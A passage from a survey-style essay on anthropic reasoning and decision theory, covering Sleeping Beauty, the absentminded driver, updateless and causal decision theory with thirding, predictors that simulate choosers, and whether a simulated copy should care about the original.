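Averaging has the same weakness as the self-sampling assumption, because the result depends on who is counted. If the average also includes one bystander who buys no ticket, the highest price rises to 57p. With eight bystanders it is 64p, and with very many it approaches 67p. As the reference class grows, Bostrom's credences move from 1/2 towards 1/3 in the same way.

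### The selfish buyer

A selfish person is harder to plan for. Call the two people the machine might create Ann and Beth, and suppose that on heads it is equally likely to create either. Ann doesn't care whether Beth gains or loses on tails. But if the coin lands heads and the machine creates only Beth, does Beth's loss matter to Ann?

It doesn't on what Armstrong called the physical view, because Ann doesn't exist, but it does on the psychological view, because the only person in that world has exactly Ann's memory and character.

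| World | Chance | Adds up gains | Averages gains | Ann, physical view | Ann, psychological view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Ann exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Beth exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Highest price | | 67p | 50p | 67p | 50p |

On the psychological view, Ann's payoffs match those of someone who averages, so she will pay up to 50p. On the physical view, her expected gain is half that of someone who adds up, so she will pay up to 67p, as they would. To apply these figures, Armstrong needed a further principle, that people should choose alike in any two situations with the same possible joint choices and the same payoffs. A causal theorist may object that this principle tacitly assumes EDT, since Ann's choice doesn't cause Beth's. Armstrong suggested treating the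 principle as a deal that all selfish people would want everyone to keep.

Replacing probability with value helps least in this case, because deciding whether Ann should care about a world with Beth in her place is no easier than deciding how likely Ann was to exist. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* treats the same disagreement as a question of fact. If you assume that you were bound to exist in any world suitable for you, you get the self-sampling assumption, but if you assume that you were more likely to exist in a world with more people, you get the self-indication assumption and become a thirder.

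### Choosing together

Identical people can assume they will choose alike. To cover people who differ, Armstrong defined a *linking* as a limit on which pairs of choices two people could make, and called it self-confirming if it becomes true because both believe it. For identical people, "We will choose alike" is self-confirming, but "We will choose differently" is not, because they would still choose alike even if they both believed it. A follower of his theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would accept it too, and then picks the act with the best expected results.

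Suppose each buyer has an even chance of liking the ticket's colour enough to value it at 5p more. At any price below 67p or above 72p, if they believe they will choose alike, they will. In between, one who likes the colour might buy while the other refuses, so they can't rely on that belief. Each then decides alone and refuses, so they do choose alike, but only because neither assumed they would.

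The method works well when people want the same thing, but people who want different things may prefer different linkings, and someone has to decide how to share the gains. Armstrong left that problem open. He claimed only that his theory brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory of choice.

### How likely a copy is and how much it counts

In the Incubator, suppose that the second person's gain counts for a fraction *v* of the first person's. The highest acceptable price is (1 + *v*)/(2 + *v*) pounds. This is 50p if the second person's gain counts for nothing, 60p if *v* is one half, and 67p if it counts in full. Any credence between the halfer's and the thirder's corresponds to some view of how much an extra copy's gain counts.

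The gap widens with more copies. If tails means the foundation runs a thousand copies of Maria and leaves the original alone, someone who counts each of them in full will pay 99.9p for the ticket. Someone who thinks identical copies add almost nothing, like Dai in the case of the hundred computers, will pay little more than 50p. They could instead describe their disagreement as being about the probability that Maria is a copy, and each would still make the same bet.

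Armstrong treated the Presumptuous Philosopher similarly. Suppose the philosopher has a trillion trillion counterparts in the larger universe and none in the smaller. On the psychological view, a selfish philosopher will bet only at even odds. A philosopher who adds up everyone's gains will accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because a trillion trillion people will win the bet if the larger universe is real. That looks less presumptuous, since he can admit that the physicists' evidence is evenly balanced.

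People who value the average welfare of everyone who ever lives can seem to expect extinction. Suppose one ticket pays £1 if humanity survives, and another pays £1 if a coin lands heads. Both events have a probability of 1/2, but survival would make the total number of people who ever live 1,000 times larger. A pound raises the average less when there are more people, so these people value the coin ticket about 500 times as much as the survival ticket. Someone who sees them choose the coin ticket might think they expect humanity to die out, although they put the chance at 1/2.

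### What the planner must want

Fallenstein's *SUDT* (2014), short for "simple updateless decision theory", reduces the approach to a small model. It consists of the possible worlds *w*, each with a prior probability *P*(*w*), the situations in which one might have to act, the actions available in each, and a value *U* for every outcome. A policy *f* assigns an action to each situation, and *o*(*w*, *f*) is the outcome of following it in world *w*. The best policy is the one that maximizes

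Σ *P*(*w*) × *U*(*o*(*w*, *f*))

There is no term for the probability of being one person rather than another.

In one example, a predictor makes a million copies of you and tosses a coin that has a one in a thousand chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, every copy wakes in a green room; if it lands tails, one wakes in a green room and the rest in red ones. Those in green rooms must say how the coin landed, and humanity survives only if they are right. You wake in a green room. Ordinary updating makes heads about a thousand times as likely as tails, so you might say "heads". But if every copy follows that rule, humanity survives only one time in a thousand. *SUDT* recommends saying "tails", which saves humanity 99.9 percent of the time.

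One reader replied that updating also gives the right answer if you count only your own share of the responsibility. On heads, a million people answer together. If each has a millionth of the responsibility, weighting the thousand-to-one odds in favour of heads by that share gives about a thousand to one in favour of saying "tails". The same correction removed the double counting when the predictor ran two copies.

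The model relies on everyone wanting the same outcome. Dai pointed out in the discussion of *SUDT* that updateless choice fits poorly with selfishness. If you copy a typical selfish person, each copy cares more about itself than about the other, so there is no single *U* to maximize. Before the scan, Maria wanted the grant for the woman who would wake up the next day. If the plan uses her values from that time, she should leave the note. If each Maria in the room has selfish values of her own, the copy gains nothing from the grant. The theory does not settle which values to use. Fallenstein, replying to another reader who had imagined someone indifferent to worlds she doesn't live in, wrote that it is not a decision theory's job to limit what people value. That is reasonable but leaves Maria's question unanswered.

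### Whether there is still something to believe

A person in the Incubator thought experiment who believes she is alone is either right or wrong. She can open the door to find out, and she may want to know even if nobody has offered her a bet. For this reason, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* treats beliefs as basic and not just as tools for choosing bets. It would be strange if she had to change her mind about a coin toss because she had become more generous or had switched from CDT to EDT.

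Defenders of the decision approach can reply that even someone who only wants to be right has to decide how to combine mistakes. If the penalty for a wrong belief is the square of its distance from the truth, and *h* is each person's credence in heads, then the penalty is (1 − *h*)² on heads and *h*² for each person on tails. Adding the two people's penalties on tails makes 1/3 the best credence, while averaging them makes it 1/2. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that wanting to be accurate is enough to determine the right credence. It doesn't help someone who wants only *her own* belief to be accurate, because she is in Ann's position.

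The other common complaint is that people must now use values to settle questions they once settled with probabilities. In Dai's later version of the two-universe example, skipping the experiment saves each of a trillion people a dollar if the universe is large, but if it is small, a power plant blows up and kills someone. Those who think the experiment is obviously worth doing must say that a trillion small savings are worth less than one life, even though they meant only that nobody yet knew how big the universe was. Dai considered changing one's morality to fit one's views about evidence, doing the reverse, or denying that the two are so closely connected, and wavered between the first two.

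Another difficulty is that people can choose what to care about. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* proposes letting each person decide how much weight to give different worlds and moments when spreading their care over them. Someone could then give happier moments more weight, which amounts to assuming that we live in the best of all possible worlds. Most people would call this wishful thinking if the weights were beliefs about what is real. The essay calls this weighting odd but doesn't rule it out.

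The strongest practical reason for linking beliefs to choices is that some combinations guarantee a loss. Before Beauty goes to sleep, someone offers her a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking, she can take another bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. Each bet also pays a few extra cents to make it slightly favourable. A thirder who follows EDT and counts both tails wakings values the second bet at ⅓ × −$20 + ⅔ × $10, which is zero before the extra cents. She therefore accepts both bets and loses about $5 however the coin lands.

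*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* replies that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the second bet. If she can't, she should act on what she believes when she wakes, and the loss is no evidence that her belief is wrong. One commenter objected that people who could change themselves would then remove both their updating and their self-centred values, leaving almost nobody who reasoned in the recommended way. This would make updating unpopular among such people without making their beliefs more accurate.

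The dispute over credence continues. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing partly because a halfer who follows EDT can refuse a game with a sure loss, while a thirder who follows EDT accepts it. But a thirder who follows CDT pays the same 67p for an Incubator ticket as the EDT halfer, so the argument supports a combination of credence and decision rule rather than halfing alone.

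*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) instead changes Beauty's goal to making her wealth grow as fast as possible. With this goal, the bets she plans on Sunday match the ones she chooses on waking. At even odds, she bets a third of her money on tails at each waking, as someone with a credence of 2/3 in tails would. But the calculation assumes that Tuesday's Beauty inherits Monday's winnings, and an original and a copy with separate wallets have no shared wealth to grow.

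## 2016 to 2024: Whether every prediction can be treated as a simulation

A thirder who follows CDT pays the same 67p for an Incubator ticket as a planner who adds up everyone's gains. She also chooses the best policy in the $101 version of counterfactual mugging if she credits each copy only with its own effect. Both results are instances of a theorem that two economists published in 1997. Under this theorem, someone who follows CDT with a thirder's credences never has a reason to abandon the best plan if everyone whose choice matters is the same person or an exact copy. Later writers asked whether this also holds when the predictor may not run a copy.

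### The absentminded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagined a man in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and at the second he will not remember whether he has passed the first. He is in much the same position as someone who may be an original or a copy, since he can't tell which of two choosers he is and has to follow one plan for both.

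If he settles on a single act, the best he can do is drive on at both exits and reach the motel. He does better by leaving the choice to chance. If he drives on with probability *x* at each exit, the plan is worth

4*x*(1 − *x*) + *x*²

which is highest when *x* is 2/3. Turning off one time in three is therefore the best plan, and it is worth 4/3.

Whether the driver still wants to follow the plan when he reaches an exit depends on how likely he thinks it is that he is at the first one. He is certain to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so a thirder puts the chance of being at the first at 3/5. Turning off is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, or 8/5 on average. Driving on from the first exit is worth 2, because he will then have a 1/3 chance of getting home and a 2/3 chance of ending up at the motel. Driving on from the second is worth 1, so driving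 on is also worth 8/5 on average, and the thirder has no reason to depart from the plan. A halfer puts the chance of being at the first exit at 2/3, so he values turning off at 4/3 and driving on at 5/3, and abandons the plan.

This calculation assumes that what the driver does at one exit has no bearing on what he does at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein also considered the opposite assumption, that he would do the same at both. Under that assumption, the only stable plan is to turn off at each exit with probability 5/9, which gives an expected payoff of about 1.19. They found some appeal in each assumption and thought neither was always right. A causal decision theorist can more easily choose the first, because what the driver does now can't change what happened at an exit he has already passed, and he will have forgotten it by the next one.

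Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, explains why thirding works. (UDT is updateless decision theory, and SIA here means thirding.) If the driver turns off slightly more often than he planned, the new plan is better when the gains from changing his act once at each exit, weighted by the expected number of times he reaches that exit, add up to more than zero. A thirder's credences are in the same proportions as those expected numbers. So if a single change looked worthwhile to a thirder at an exit, a slightly different plan would have been better from the start. The argument also covers Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, on the assumption that the predictor runs a copy.

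The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld replied to Taylor's post with a matching result for EDT and double halfing. A follower of EDT counts the choices of everyone in a world. This cancels the halfer's division of that world's probability, leaving the value of the plan. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats both pairings, CDT with thirding and EDT with double halfing, as natural alternatives to picking the best plan outright.

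### Stable plans that are not the best

The theorem does not work in reverse. If the driver's payoffs are changed to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the end of the road, his best plan is to drive on at both exits. But a driver who expects always to turn off is sure that he is at the first exit, because he would never reach the second. If he drove on just this once, he would expect to turn off at the next exit and get nothing, so he turns off now and gets 1. Turning off with probability 3/4 at each exit is also ratifiable, although its expected payoff is only 0.875, the lowest of any plan.

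Taylor compares this to a team whose members all want the same thing but are stuck with a poor combination of choices, because no member can improve it by changing alone. In 2022, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer worked out exactly which plans allow this. As Cooper and colleagues restate the result, a plan is ratifiable for a causal thirder exactly when its value does not slope upwards towards any available act. If the value of each plan is pictured as the height of the ground, the highest peak meets this condition, but so can a lower peak or the level floor of a valley. In the changed version of the driver's problem, always turning off is a lower peak and turning off three times in four is the valley floor.

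Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to games with several players and showed that every finite game, including the walker's, has at least one stable outcome of this kind. But someone who wants the best plan still has to compare whole plans, as an updateless chooser does. The credences can justify sticking to that plan, but they don't identify it.

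### A predictor that is right three times in four

Cooper and colleagues asked whether every problem like Newcomb's can be turned into one with copies, so that the theorem applies to it. They began with a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time. Judged beforehand, the expected payoff is $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking both, a difference of $499,000.

One way to get this accuracy is to toss a coin. On heads, the predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it runs a copy of the chooser and fills the box only if the copy takes one box. As in Sleeping Beauty with a copy in place of the second waking, the chance of being the copy is 1/4 for a halfer and 1/3 for a thirder. For a causal theorist, the advantage of taking one box is then

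- halfing: ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $1,000 = $249,250
- thirding: ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 = about $332,667

Both take one box, but only the thirder can rely on this reasoning. She in effect divides the $499,000 difference between the policies by 1.5, the average number of choosers, so her figure always has the same sign as that difference. The halfer's figure can have the wrong sign, as it would if the prize were $2,500. Taking one box would then be better by $250 on average, but the halfer would compare ¼ × $2,500 with ¾ × $1,000 and take both.

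The problem doesn't require a coin, however. The predictor might always run one copy and reverse the copy's answer a quarter of the time. Or it might run two copies, pick one at random, and reverse that one's answer a quarter of the time. All three predictors are right 75 percent of the time.

| What the predictor does | Thirder's chance of being a copy | How much one copy's choice raises the chance of the prize | Advantage of one box |
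|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one copy if a coin lands tails | 1/3 | 100 points | $332,667 |
| Runs one copy, sometimes reverses its answer | 1/2 | 50 points | $249,500 |
| Runs two copies, follows one, sometimes reverses its answer | 2/3 | 25 points | $166,333 |

The advice is the same in every row, and it would be the same for any prize. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in general, the ratifiable plans do not depend on which simulations one supposes the predictor to run, as long as they produce the right behaviour. So a chooser who knows how accurate the predictor is, but not how it works, can't infer how likely she is to be a copy. If the predictor ran a million extra copies and ignored them all, she would almost certainly be a copy, but her best choice would not change.

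### The twin who acts as if running simulations

Their harder example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora has taken a drug that stops her forming memories, and the police wake her twice to ask. If Theodora testifies either time, Dorothea suffers the consequences. The table gives the value of each outcome to Dorothea.

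| | Theodora is silent both times | Theodora testifies at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea is silent | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea testifies | 5 | 2 |

Whatever Theodora does, testifying is worth 2 to Dorothea. Whatever Dorothea does, Theodora's silence is worth 3 to her. The twins reason alike, though not identically. If Dorothea stays silent with probability *x*, she expects Theodora to stay silent at each waking with probability

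*F*(*x*) = 1/6 + 2*x*² − (4/3)*x*³

which rises from 1/6 when Dorothea is certain to testify to 5/6 when she is certain to stay silent.

Theodora isn't simulating anybody, but she behaves exactly as she would if, at each waking, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. If Dorothea thinks of her this way, there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, and a thirder puts the chance of being simulated at 6/7.

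One simulated Dorothea can change the majority only if the other two at that waking disagree, which has a probability of 2*x*(1 − *x*). Her silence then raises the chance of Theodora's silence at that waking from 1/6 to 5/6, an increase of 2/3. This helps only if Theodora is also silent at the other waking, which has a probability of *F*(*x*), and it is then worth 3. Multiplying these together gives 4*x*(1 − *x*)*F*(*x*). The real Dorothea's silence costs 2. The overall advantage of silence is therefore

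6/7 × 4*x*(1 − *x*)*F*(*x*) − 1/7 × 2

This is zero when *x* is about 0.36 or 0.88. For someone choosing a plan beforehand, each plan is worth 2(1 − *x*) + 3*F*(*x*)².

| Dorothea's chance of silence | Value of the plan | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 (the lowest) | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 (the highest) | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best plan is ratifiable, as the theorem requires, but so is the worst, which is always to testify. If Dorothea expects the other simulations to testify, she knows that her vote can't change the majority, so she may as well testify too. Always staying silent isn't ratifiable, because if she is sure the others will be silent, her vote again can't change the majority and she may as well testify. When her plan gives silence a probability between 36 and 88 percent, silence looks better to her than testifying, and outside that range it looks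 worse. If she keeps adjusting her plan toward whichever option looks better, she will end up at 88 percent from any starting point above 36 percent, and at zero from any starting point below it.

### How close the simulations have to be

Not every dependence can take this form. If a predictor runs *N* simulations and reacts to what they do, the chance of any particular reaction is a polynomial in *x* with no power higher than *N*. Cooper and colleagues proved that a polynomial dependence corresponds to some set of simulations if it can be written in terms of the probabilities of the acts with no negative coefficients. With two possible acts, a polynomial dependence fails this condition only if the reaction is certain or impossible at some *x* strictly between 0 and 1, but not at every *x*.

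Suppose a predictor rings a bell with probability 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the probability that a person takes a given action. It never rings for someone who always does the same thing, and it always rings for someone who decides by tossing a fair coin. No finite number of simulations could reproduce this behavior. If the predictor simulates the coin-tosser *N* times, there is some chance that every simulation does the same thing. The predictor must then stay silent, because it would get the same results from someone who never varies, so it can't be certain to ring for the coin-tosser.

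In a second version of the twins' problem, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2. If she would otherwise be silent with probability *x*, her actual chance of silence is 0.8*x* + 0.1. She expects Theodora to be silent at *both* wakings with that same probability, so Theodora's chance of silence at each waking is the square root of 0.8*x* + 0.1. This square root is not a polynomial, but Theodora's behaviour is close to what it would be if she ran many simulations, used the proportion who were silent as an estimate of *x*, and applied the formula to that estimate. Cooper and colleagues show that simulations can approximate any continuous dependence, meaning one that never jumps, as closely as one likes. As the approximation improves, the best plans for the approximate problems approach the best plans for the real one.

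In this version the best plan is always to stay silent, which is worth 2.9, compared with 2.1 for always trying to testify. With 1,000 simulations at each waking, Dorothea's chance of being simulated is 2,000 in 2,001, but one simulation's silence raises the chance that Theodora is silent throughout by only about 0.0004. The expected gain from silence is about 0.0012 and the expected loss is about 0.0008, so Dorothea stays silent.

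Someone could abuse this method by choosing approximations with so many tiny ripples that almost any plan sits on a level spot, which would make almost any plan the limit of ratifiable ones. But whichever approximations one chooses, some sequence of ratifiable plans approaches the set of best plans.

It is also possible to get an exact answer by matching Theodora's behaviour only near the plan that Dorothea expects to follow. A causal theorist asks whether to depart from that plan once, so she needs to know how Theodora would respond to a slight change in it, but not to a completely different plan. If Dorothea expects to be silent, a single simulation at each waking is enough. Theodora is silent with a probability of about 0.95 if the simulation is silent, and about 0.53 if it isn't. There are now two simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Silence gains 1.2 for a simulated Dorothea and costs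 the real one 1.6, because the drug may overrule her. The result is

⅔ × 1.2 − ⅓ × 1.6 = 0.27

and she sticks to the plan. This works exactly when the dependence is differentiable, which means that it has a definite slope at every plan. The drawback is that Theodora's supposed simulations now vary with what Dorothea expects to do. Cooper and colleagues accept this, because they want beliefs that justify following a good plan once one expects to follow it.

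### Weights in place of simulations

The same paper also offers a rule that mentions no simulations at all. Its name is Generalised Generalised Thirding, because "Generalised Thirding" was already in use for thirding with any number of copies. Call anything whose behaviour depends on one's own a dependant. Each dependant *j* gets a weight *ρⱼ* and a translation, which specifies what the dependant does when one "chooses" in its place. If one shifts one's plan slightly towards some act, the dependant's behaviour moves towards its translation of that act at *ρⱼ* times the rate. With *nⱼ* as the expected number of times the dependant acts, the credence in being dependant *j* is

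*ρⱼ* × *nⱼ* / Σ (*ρₖ* × *nₖ*)

where the sum runs over all dependants. In words, the weight measures how strongly the dependant's behaviour responds to one's own. An exact copy can have a weight of 1, the Theodora who follows the majority of three simulations can have a weight of 3, and something that takes no notice of one can have a weight of 0.

In the version with the square root, suitable weights are 2 for each of Theodora's two acts and 0.8 for the drugged Dorothea. Dorothea's credence in being Theodora is then 4/4.8, or 5/6. If she is Theodora, silence raises the chance that Theodora is silent both times by 0.2, a gain of 0.6. If she is Dorothea, silence loses 2. The expected advantage of silence is therefore 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2, or 1/6. Cooper and colleagues prove that whenever the dependence is differentiable, the best plan is ratifiable under this rule. They also prove that the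 ratifiable plans are again those from which the value has no upward slope.

But it is hard to see the 5/6 as a probability. For the same twins and the same plan, the chance was 2/3 with the single simulations and 99.95 percent with the thousand simulations. We can always get another figure by raising a weight and compensating with a translation in which each choice has less effect. The decision depends only on the product of the credence and the effect. Dorothea's credence therefore reflects how much of Theodora's responsiveness we have chosen to express as a probability, and nothing about Theodora can show that we chose correctly. When somebody really runs a known number of copies, as in Maria's case, the probability does have a right answer, at least once we have decided between halfing and thirding.

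### Where the method fails

All these results require the dependence to be continuous. In the paper's counterexample, a predictor gives someone a bottle of wine. The day before, it poisoned the wine if it predicted that the person would drink with *any* probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1, leaving the bottle alone is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. The best plan is never to drink. But a person who expects to follow that plan is sure that the wine is good, so one drink looks like a gain of 1. If she is instead the prediction, her choice makes no difference, because the real person won't drink anyway. She will therefore drink if she has any credence in being the real person.

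Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating belief can make the best plan ratifiable here if it meets two conditions. The first is that the theory gives some credence to being an exact copy of oneself that has a chance of existing. The second is that it gives no credence to being in a situation that one's own plan rules out. The best plan could be ratifiable if the chooser gave more than one chance in 101 to holding poisoned wine, although on her own plan nobody has poisoned it. She would then be treating the person with the poisoned bottle, who is only a hypothetical copy, as someone she might be. But allowing such beliefs does not produce a satisfactory general theory. If a predictor rounds the chooser's probability down to the nearest step, a theory that always approved the best plan would, in some problems, have to approve every plan that gives both acts some chance.

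The wine counterexample is not a problem if the predictor works by sampling, because no finite number of simulations can distinguish a person who never drinks from one who drinks once in a trillion times. If the predictor runs 1,000 simulations and poisons the wine when any of them drinks, there is no jump, and the best plan is to drink about one time in 200,000. But the counterexample stands against a predictor that reads a program's code, which might be able to tell whether the chance of drinking is exactly zero.

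The results also require that copies can randomize independently. In another of the paper's examples, a person may pay $1 for one of two boxes or buy nothing. A predictor has run a copy of her and put $3 in the box that the copy did not take, or in either box at random if the copy bought nothing. If she and the copy can toss separate coins, choosing a box at random earns 50 cents on average. If they can't, the original would choose the same box as the copy and find it empty, so the best plan is to buy nothing. But if she expects to buy nothing, she will reason that either box offers an even chance of $3 for $1 if she is the original, and that her choice makes no difference if she is the copy, since the original won't buy. She will therefore buy a box. Cooper and colleagues add that no other starting belief about her own behaviour would lead her to refuse.

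This assumption excludes more cases than it seems to. A computer program usually gets its "random" numbers from a fixed calculation, so an exact copy given the same inputs would get the same numbers. The copies most like the original are therefore the least likely to satisfy the assumption.

### Being whatever chooses as one does

Cooper and colleagues suggest a reason to take credences like Dorothea's literally. Perhaps an agent should identify with anything that has the same functional properties as it does, and so treat a prediction certain to match its choice as an exact copy of itself. Oesterheld had similarly proposed, in a comment on Taylor's post, that an agent should identify with every object in the world whose behaviour is perfectly correlated with its own.

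Cooper and colleagues illustrate the need for such a rule with twins who wear differently coloured shoes. Dorothea's are red and Theodora's are blue, and the twins are otherwise sure to choose alike. Dorothea can tell which twin she is by looking down. If she gives credence only to being people who see what she sees, she can't suppose that she is Theodora, so if she is a causal theorist, she testifies. Theodora does the same, and both do worse than if they had stayed silent, even though the colour of their shoes has nothing to do with the decision. Cooper and colleagues get the better result by leaving out what each chooser observes, so Dorothea can see her red shoes and still give weight to being the twin in blue.

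That is no longer a self-locating belief in the usual sense. The twin in blue is a decision copy of Dorothea but not a subjective duplicate, and Dorothea has conclusive evidence that she is not the twin. Under the same rule, Maria would have to give some credence to being the accountant's ten-line program, which has no experiences. Functionalism doesn't support this, because it takes a mind to be a whole pattern of causes and effects, not a single matching answer. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Neal takes the opposing view about predictors that do not simulate anyone.

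Which agents you count as yourself can also change what you learn from your own existence. *Naturalized induction* describes two possible worlds, each with an agent in a room with a button. The agents are similar and want the same things. The button does 1 unit of good in the first world and 50 units of harm in the second, and you know that the agent in the first world is you. If you count the other agent as you too, you can't tell which world is real, so you shouldn't press the button. If you don't, your existence rules out the second world, and you can safely press it. A mistake about who counts as you could therefore lead you to do 50 units of harm or miss 1 unit of good.

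The AI researcher Nate Soares instead separates a person from the procedure they use for simple choices. A predictor might have no idea what Soares would draw on a sheet of paper and still be sure which box he would take. It would have worked out the result of his decision procedure, which many other people may share, without reproducing him. Soares therefore says that the procedure controls the prediction and he doesn't. He still takes one box, because the procedure gives the same answer wherever it runs. His argument is closer to Drescher's than to Neal's, and it doesn't require him to think he might be the prediction. It seems the better defense of one-boxing when the predictor simulates nobody, although a causal theorist will object that one's act doesn't cause the prediction just because the same procedure gives the same answer in both places.

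### One set of values for every copy

Identifying with Theodora raises a further problem, because she wants a short sentence for herself. If Dorothea really might be Theodora, it is unclear why she should make Theodora's choice according to what is good for Dorothea. The mathematics avoids this question by assuming a single utility function for each decision problem. The function assigns a value to every final outcome, and the chooser uses it whichever copy or dependant she supposes herself to be. This is harmless for the absentminded driver, since the same man wakes up at home or at the motel whichever exit he is at now. In the other cases, it means assuming that a copy cares about the original as much as the original cares about herself.

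Sometimes very little depends on this. With the predictor that is right 75 percent of the time, a thirder takes one box if a copy's care weight is above 1/500, whichever of the three sets of simulations she has in mind. The majority-following twin is more demanding. If simulated Dorotheas value the real one's gains at a fraction *c*, the advantage of silence becomes

6/7 × 4*c* × *x*(1 − *x*)*F*(*x*) − 1/7 × 2

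The product *x*(1 − *x*)*F*(*x*) is never more than about 0.147, so if *c* is below about 0.57, this is negative for every *x*. The only ratifiable plan is then to testify, so copies who care half as much about Dorothea as she does about herself don't help her.

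## 2026: Whether a simulated person has reason to care about the real one

In 2006, Neal assumed in half a sentence that a simulated person would care about the real one. He defended that assumption in *When to take one box, when to take two*, published in August 2026. The paper argues that CDT gives the right answer to every version of Newcomb's problem, but that the answer depends on how the predictor works. The chooser should take both boxes if the predictor sorts people into broad categories, but only one if it simulates the chooser's thoughts, provided that the simulated chooser wants the original to have the money.

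### Two choosers and four possibilities

As in Neal's earlier version, the predictor runs one detailed simulation, and the chance of being the copy is 1/2. The other chooser may take one box or both, which gives four possible situations. The table lists what the original receives in each.

| Your choice | You are the original, and the copy took one | You are the original, and the copy took both | You are the copy, and the original takes one | You are the copy, and the original takes both |
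|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes is better in the first two columns, the only ones in the ordinary problem, but taking one box is better in the other two. Averaging the last row at even odds gives the familiar $499,500 advantage for taking one box, however accurate the predictor is.

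Someone who follows EDT also treats the choice as evidence about the other chooser. Neal finds that if the predictor is right with probability *R*, the advantage of taking one box is $999,000 × *R*. At an accuracy of 99.99 percent, that is about $998,900, twice the figure under causal decision theory.

Splitting the evidential figure in two shows where the difference comes from:

$499,500 + (2*R* − 1) × $499,500

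The first part is the effect of your own choice. The second is the value of your choice as evidence about the other chooser, who is more likely to take one box if you do. When *R* is 1/2, your choice is no evidence about the other's, and the two theories give the same figure. As *R* approaches one, the second part becomes as large as the first.

### Choosing as if real

Every amount in the table goes to the original. If the copy doesn't care what the original receives, the last two columns don't matter to it, and the chooser should decide as if certain of being the original.

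Causal and evidential decision theory then disagree again. A causal theorist takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. An evidential theorist takes one, because this is strong evidence that the original will find the million. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the expected advantage of taking one box is still about $499,400. So when there is one accurate simulation, what the copy wants affects the causal theorist's choice but not the evidential theorist's.

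Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the copy not to care about the original, because their thoughts are nearly identical and the chooser can never rule out being the original. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because being unsure who you are doesn't settle what you should want if you turn out to be the copy. If two women hold raffle tickets and neither knows which ticket is hers, each has a reason to think about both tickets, but neither has a reason to hope that the other woman wins.

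A copy is likely to sympathize with the real person because their thoughts are similar. Maria's copy remembers her childhood and worries about her debts, and it would be odd if none of this made it wish her well. But even if copies would feel this way, it doesn't follow that a copy without such feelings would be making a mistake.

### Caring only about "me"

In a footnote, Neal goes further and doubts that the indifference is coherent. The indifferent copy cares about "me" but not about other people, however closely they resemble it. He argues that who I am changes from minute to minute, so this kind of concern would also exclude the person I will be in an hour. Since choices affect only the future, an egoist who thinks this way would have no reason to do anything.

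The natural reply is that my future self is more than somebody who resembles me. He will remember what I decide today and act on my intentions, whereas the original will never remember what the copy decided. The copy and the original share a past up to the scan, but neither continues from the other. An egoist who is a copy can therefore care about everyone who continues from him, which includes his future selves but not the original.

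*Personal identity and division* (Speaks 2018) quotes a case of Parfit's that is a problem for this reply. Parfit had taken sleeping pills that erased his memory of the last half hour before he fell asleep, so if he solved a practical problem in that time, he had to write himself a letter about it. He once found such a letter under his razor.

During that half hour, Parfit is related to the next day's man much as a copy is to the original. They share a past up to a certain moment, and the later man remembers nothing Parfit does after it. Yet Parfit surely still has a reason to care whether that man wakes up in pain. The copy's choice also resembles the letter, because it benefits the original, who has no memory of it.

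The egoist can answer that the man who wakes up has the same brain. According to Speaks, Parfit held that the brain matters only because it carries our memories and character. But in the half hour before sleep, people still care about the next day even though their brains will not carry the new memories forward, so they may care about the brain or body for its own sake. The pill case therefore defeats the egoist's reply if that reply rests on memory and intention, but not if it rests on the body.

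Strict identity is harder to defend as the thing that matters. Suppose surgeons can save a dying patient only by moving half of her brain into a new body, and they can try this with either half or with both. Each operation has a 60 percent chance of success. If both succeed, there are two survivors, and Parfit thinks that neither is the patient. If she cared only about being a survivor herself, she should therefore choose one operation, with its 60 percent chance of success, over two, which give a 48 percent chance that exactly one succeeds. But as Speaks points out, it seems obvious that she should have both, since that gives an 84 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Both survivors would continue from her, though, so the example doesn't show that she should also care about someone on a separate branch.

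*Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that, by Parfit's own definitions, the relation he thinks matters in survival holds between the branches of a duplicated person as well as along each branch. It uses this against Parfit, whose argument it considers incoherent. But a copy who accepted Parfit's view could treat this relation as a reason to care about the original.

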